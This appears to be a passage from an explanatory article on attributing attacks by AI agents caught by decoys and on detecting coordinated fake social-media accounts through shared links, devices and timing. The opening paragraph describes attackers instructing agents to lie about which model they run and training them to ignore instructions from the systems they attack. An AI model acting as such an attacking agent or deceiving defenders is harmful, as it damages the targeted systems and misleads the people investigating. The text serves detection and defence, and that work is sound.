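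A decoy can show that an AI agent is attacking, even one that runs on a private computer, but it rarely shows which model the agent uses. The decoy's owner could ask the agent, but models can be wrong about their own names, and an attacker can tell an agent to lie. The internet address behind the attack may belong to a relay or another victim. Attackers can also train their agents to ignore instructions from the systems they attack, which would make those agents harder to tell from ordinary scripts. The number of agents that a decoy catches is therefore a poor estimate of how many there are.

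### False accounts and what they do

Social platforms can look for fake accounts without determining whether a person or a model wrote the posts. A model can word each account's posts differently, so a search for copied text won't link them. But the accounts may still have been created on the same day, used the same devices, or shared the same links within minutes of each other.

If two unrelated accounts have a 1 in 20 chance of sharing a given link in the same ten minutes, they have a 1 in 3.2 million chance of matching on five links. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so roughly 156,000 pairs would still match on five links by chance. With ten links, the expected number of chance matches falls below one.

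Real accounts do not always act independently, however. Fans of the same football club may share a result as soon as the match ends, and members of a political party may post at an agreed time. A platform therefore needs more evidence, such as a shared device or payment card, before it removes any account.

This method works just as well against people who write every post themselves or who, like the operators of the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, carry on after a chatbot refuses to help. It cannot show whether a campaign used AI.
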